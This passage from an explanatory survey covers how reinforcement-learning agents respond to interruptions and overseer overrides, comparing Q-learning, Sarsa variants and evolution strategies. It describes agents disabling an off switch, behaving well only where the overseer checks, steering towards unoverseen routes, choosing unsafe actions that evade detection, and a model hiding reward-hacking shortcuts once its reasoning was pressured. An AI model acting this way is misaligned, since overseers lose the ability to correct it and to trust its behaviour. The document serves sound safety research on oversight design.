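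INT(π)(a | s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

The agent learns from the experience that this mixture produces. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any interruption policy, there is a schedule that raises θ towards 1 under which π still becomes optimal for the task without interruptions.

θ has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops at the same point can't find out what lies beyond it. One schedule that works for Q-learning is θ = 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state, with c between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the stop button fails 10% of the time after 100 visits and 1% of the time after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. An overseer that has to block every unsafe action can't accept any such failures, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

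### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa, a similar on-policy algorithm, is not. Both update the value of an action using the reward and the estimated value of the next step. They differ in which next action they use:

Q-learning target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over all actions a′

Sarsa target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed next

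Once the warehouse robot is outside, it can either carry a box, which is worth 1, or shut down, which is worth 0. Without discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1, the value of the better action. The forced shutdowns affect only its estimate for shutting down. Sarsa averages over the actions actually taken next, including the forced shutdowns, so it values going outside at 0.5 and learns to sort boxes instead.

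Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a variant called Safe Sarsa. Its update draws the next action, a′, from the agent's own policy, even if the overseer then forces a different action.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* also proves a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent. This is a counterexample to the argument that a sufficiently capable agent must resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. In the proof, the chance that an interruption fails shrinks very slowly and is still about 7% after a million steps. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together and that an overseer can interrupt separately.

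Ignoring interruptions isn't always desirable. If someone shuts a robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down what it is carrying first, but an agent that expects no interruption has no reason to. Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions to future work.

Their definition also assumes that the reward already describes the task correctly, so the agent has nothing to learn from the interruption. This holds in the rain example. But if an overseer brakes because a car is about to hit a wall, the designer may well want the agent to learn to brake.

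### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to any change in an agent's actions. They add one element to the usual Markov decision process, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Because P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model covers overseers that look at more than the proposed action, such as one that first tests the agent in a simulation or inspects its neural network.

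If overrides reduce an agent's reward, training can favour two kinds of response:

- With an *adversarial state incentive*, the agent steers towards states where overrides are rarer or less costly.
- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, the agent shapes its policy so that the overseer intervenes less in the current state.

Despite its name, the second incentive can be useful. An agent that proposes safe actions because the overseer replaces unsafe ones is doing what its designer hoped for. The incentive becomes a problem when the agent's policy looks acceptable to the overseer but isn't.

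Whether an agent acquires these incentives depends on the objective its learning algorithm optimizes. Langlois and Everitt compare four objectives. All four lead to an optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but they can lead to different policies when an overseer overrides the agent's actions.

| Objective | Example algorithm | How the agent judges an action's future | State incentive | Policy incentive |
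|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Total reward the policy really earns | yes | yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | Best next action, as if it will run | no | no |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | Next action from the agent's own policy | no | no |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Next action that is actually executed | yes | no |

Evolution strategies try many variations of a policy and favour the ones with the highest total reward. They treat the world as a black box, so they favour any change that raises the reward, including one that does so by reducing overrides.

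The Bellman optimality objective looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

P_A doesn't appear in this equation, so the solution is the best policy for a world without an overseer, even if the agent trained with one. Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, leads to the same policy.

Empirical Sarsa, the standard version of the algorithm, accounts for overrides in later steps but assumes that its current choice will be carried out. It may therefore avoid places where overrides are common, but if it ends up in one anyway, it makes the same proposals as before.

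This objective sometimes has no solution. Suppose an overseer intervenes only if the agent always chooses a certain action. That action may look best while the agent sometimes chooses another, but once the agent always chooses it, the override makes it look worse than the alternatives.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on which next action its update uses.

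### Three test environments

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small environments. In the first, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and a random event reverses its choice 10% of the time. In both places it can either complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

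If the agent enters reality, the overseer checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task, which results in a loss of 3 points. The check is imperfect because the agent may behave differently in the simulation than in reality.

In the second environment, an agent walks to a goal through a corridor where a supervisor may stop it for the rest of the attempt. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button that disables the off switch, but doing so lengthens its path. In the third, an agent can drink a bottle of whisky on the way to its goal. This earns a small reward, but 90% of its later actions are replaced by random ones. The whisky's effect represents damage the agent does to itself, which it should avoid.

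The average rewards in the table follow from each algorithm's choices and include the 10% of reversals.

| Algorithm | Task chosen | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploit | exploit | −2.6 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploit | exploit | 0.6 | yes | no |
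| Evolution strategies | reality | complete | exploit | 2.7 | yes | no |

Always completing the task in reality would have earned 1.8 on average. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned much less because the overseer kept stopping them and they never adapted. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation because its value estimates accounted for being stopped in reality. Evolution strategies earned the most, with a policy that behaved well only where the overseer looked.

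Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring agents may be the most desirable, because they openly try to exploit the flaw in the reward, which lets the overseer see and fix it.

The results for the first environment were the same in all 100 training runs of each algorithm. They were less stable for the off switch, where some Virtual Sarsa agents alternated between strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt think this was probably because the learning rate was fixed.

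### How the record decides what the agent ignores

No algorithm behaved as intended with both the off switch and the whisky. An agent that ignored changes to its actions left the switch alone but drank the whisky, and an agent that accounted for them did the reverse.

A designer can teach a Q-learning agent to avoid the whisky without teaching it to resist the off switch by choosing which actions to record. Suppose a drunk agent proposes to move right but moves left. If the training data contains the executed action, "left", the agent doesn't learn that drinking disrupts its moves. If the data contains the proposed action, "right", the agent learns that its moves often go wrong after drinking, and avoids the whisky. The designer could therefore record proposed actions for the whisky and executed ones for the off switch.

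When an overseer overrides an action, the algorithm can likewise record either the executed action or the proposed one. An algorithm that records the executed action *can* ignore overrides, while one that records the proposed action treats them as part of the environment and plans around them. Most methods in the survey described earlier record the proposed action, so their agents have a reason to avoid overrides that reduce their reward.

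This rule has three limits. Recording the executed action isn't enough, since Empirical Sarsa does so and still accounts for later overrides. The convergence proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which can't happen if an overseer always blocks some actions. Finally, recording proposals makes the overseer part of the agent's environment only if the override depends on the agent's policy in the current state, which isn't true of an overseer that tests the agent's behavior in a simulation.

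Planning around overrides is also useful because it lets an agent learn to earn as much reward under a perfect filter as the best safe policy would. A masked agent also plans around overrides when it counts only safe actions in its targets. The resulting estimates are correct, but they also give the agent a reason to go where the mask is less restrictive.

The four objectives don't cover every common algorithm. Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm, in a task where the world tended to execute the actions that the policy made least likely. The three actions were worth 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the best action and earned −0.46 on average. Evolution strategies mostly proposed the worst action and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals between the actions worth 1 and 0 and earned −0.54, less than any of the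 others. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise explanation of this behaviour to future work. PPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments described earlier, is also a policy gradient method, so the results for Q-learning and Sarsa may not predict how PPO agents respond to overrides.

### An overseen route and an unoverseen one

The choice of substitute can affect an agent that plans around overrides. Suppose, for example, that the agent can take one of two routes. An overseer checks its actions on the first, which is worth 10 if there is no override. Nobody checks the second, which is worth 7.

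If an override lowers the value of the overseen route by more than 3 points, the agent does better on the unoverseen route. The agent therefore avoids oversight when a fallback leaves the overseen route worth 5, but not when a substitute leaves it worth 8. Once the agent is on the unoverseen route, the overseer can't prevent anything it does.

Overrides may not happen on every trip. If one happens with probability p and leaves the route worth v, the overseen route is worth

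10 − p(10 − v)

With the fallback, the agent leaves if the overseer intervenes on more than 60% of trips, but with the better substitute it stays even if the overseer intervenes every time. Unnecessary overrides count as much as justified ones, so a check with many false alarms also gives the agent a reason to leave. A penalty of 2 points per override would cancel the advantage of the better substitute by lowering the substitute's value from 8 to 6.

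An agent that ignores overrides would always take the first route, even if the fallback left it with 5 points every time.

### When overrides are too cheap

There is also an opposing pressure. If being overridden costs little, the agent has little reason to learn safe behaviour.

Suppose the agent could learn to propose a safe action that makes the overseen route worth 8.5. An agent whose proposals the overseer always replaces then compares three values:

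| Substitute | Value after an override | Advantage over the unoverseen route | Gain from learning the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 5 | −2 | 3.5 |
| Better substitute | 8 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two columns add up to 1.5 in both rows. In general, the advantage of staying is v − 7 and the gain from learning is 8.5 − v, so their sum doesn't depend on v. A better substitute raises the advantage of staying and lowers the gain from learning by the same amount, and a penalty does the reverse.

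To increase both, the designer has to change something other than the substitute. A less strict check might let through safe actions worth more than 8.5. Extending oversight to the second route would prevent the agent from avoiding it, so the designer could make overrides worse for the agent without driving it away.

Once the agent has learned the safe action, the overseen route is worth 8.5 regardless of which action the overseer would have substituted, so the agent stays. The agent therefore has the strongest incentive to leave while it is still learning, or if the overseer rejects so many safe actions that the agent can't avoid overrides. If the fallback lowers the agent's reward, the outcome may depend on whether the agent discovers the safe action or the other route first.

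The figure-of-eight drone's dependence on its filter and the extra fuel that penalised agents burned in the remote power system are both consistent with these pressures. But neither experiment let the agent choose between an option with oversight and one without, so they don't test the first pressure directly.

### The four designs compared

The four designs produce different values in the lane example. The unsafe lanes are worth 8 and 9, and the best safe lane is worth 6. Suppose another road, which nobody oversees, is worth 5. The table applies to an agent that keeps proposing an unsafe lane and learns from its proposals.

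| Design | Value after an override | Advantage over the unoverseen road | Gain from proposing the best safe lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback (pull over) | 0 | −5 | 6 |
| Projection | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Resampling | 4.7 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Ranked choice | 6 | 1 | 0 |

A fallback gives the agent the strongest incentive to learn, but also the strongest incentive to avoid oversight. Both incentives grow the longer the fallback keeps control and the further it pushes the agent from its goal. A better fallback, such as the planner by Banerjee and colleagues, weakens both.

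Projection is in between in this example, but its position depends on whether the nearest safe action is a good one. Action aliasing may also stop an agent from learning even though learning would benefit it.

Ranked choice gives the agent the least reason to leave and no reason to change its first choice. The agent does have a reason to learn which safe action is best, because its ranking still has to be good.

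Resampling is similar, except that the agent's later draws may be worse than its best safe option, which gives it some reason to make good safe actions more likely. This reason weakens as the agent improves and the value after an override approaches 6.

The table omits masking because a masked agent never proposes an unsafe lane. It has no override to avoid and learns to choose the best safe lane, so it prefers the overseen road by 1 point. But if the other road were worth 7, the agent would leave the overseen road, and the overseer couldn't predict this from the agent's override rate, which is zero.

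Ending a language model agent's task after a rejection sets the agent back more than returning a reason and letting it finish the harmless part. If developers trained agents under such guardrails, ending the task would probably create more pressure to avoid rejections of any kind. The guardrail trials described earlier didn't test this.

### Penalties for overrides

A penalty can teach an agent to choose safe actions, but it can also teach the agent to choose unsafe actions that the overseer detects less often. Both reduce the penalty, because it applies only when the overseer notices a problem.

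Suppose a safe action is worth 6, and an unsafe one is worth 9 if the overseer misses it. If the overseer catches it, the substitute is worth 6 and the agent loses a penalty of m. With a detection rate of d, proposing the unsafe action is worth

9(1 − d) + (6 − m)d

The agent prefers the safe action if m is greater than 3(1 − d)/d:

| Detection rate | Smallest penalty that makes the safe action better |
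|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 27 |

With a penalty of 1 and a detection rate of 90%, the unsafe action is worth 5.4, which is less than the safe action. But if the overseer catches some other unsafe action only half the time, that action is worth 7, and training would favour it over the safe one even if the agent has no concept of an overseer. A larger penalty helps only if detection doesn't fall too far, and it also makes routes without oversight more attractive.

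*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) combined penalties with blocking in three Atari games. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours and blocked and replaced the actions that would cause a "catastrophe". The agent received a penalty each time. A classifier then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over as overseer.

In two of the games, the agents caused no catastrophes and learned to play well. In the third, where catastrophes were more varied, the final version of the classifier reduced them about fiftyfold but didn't eliminate them. An earlier version failed late in training, when the agent came across a harmful behaviour that earned extra points and that the classifier didn't recognise. The catastrophe rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no overseer. Correcting mistakes in the classifier's training data reduced the rate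 by a factor of 20.

This happened because the agent explored at random and training reinforced whatever earned more reward. The agent didn't need to understand the classifier. In Pong, one of the two simpler games, the classifier blocked every catastrophe, even those attempted by an agent previously rewarded for causing them. The agent's incentives did no damage there because no catastrophe got through for training to reinforce.

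Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received the penalty but weren't blocked. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because they forgot the penalty. Once an agent rarely tried the harmful action, it was rarely penalized, and the probability of trying it sometimes rose again. Even after an agent had mastered the game, this probability ranged from one in a billion to 30%. So a penalty may fail to make an agent reliably safe even if every harmful action is detected.

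Where possible, it helps to penalise the harm itself. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, the agents that were most reliably safe on their own had trained without an overseer and with a penalty for actual violations. A simulator can detect every speed-limit violation, so those agents couldn't reduce the penalty by avoiding detection. When nobody can measure a harm exactly, the penalty has to rely on someone's judgement. An agent that learns from human takeovers, as in *RLIF*, learns to avoid takeovers, and this teaches it to be safe only if the person notices every serious mistake.

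Google reported a related effect in October 2026, after analysing a small training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned reward without doing the task as intended. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

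| Change over the training run | |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts | fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% |
| Shortcuts the model didn't mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned shortcuts about equally often throughout training. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less. The result is only analogous to overrides, because no overseer replaced the model's actions. But as with overrides, the training signal depended on a visible sign of the behaviour, and training can remove that sign while leaving the behaviour in place.

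### Giving agents a reason to seek oversight

An agent can also learn to ask for oversight if asking earns more reward than acting alone. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns whether to act or ask, and at the same time an overseer learns whether to step in. The game penalizes both unnecessary oversight and acting alone when asking would have been safer.

The experiments used simulated tool-use tasks for language model agents. In all 10 successful training runs, the agent asked in at least 97.9% of risky states and the overseer stepped in at least 98% of the time. In safe states, both rates started around 40–50% and generally fell below 10%, although one agent still asked 19% of the time and earned less as a result.

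This reward lowers the value of the route without oversight whenever that route is dangerous. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the overseer in risky states, and the penalty for asking discourages it from relying on the overseer elsewhere. But the training signal has to mark which states are risky, and an agent could still learn to act alone in a dangerous state that is mislabeled as safe.
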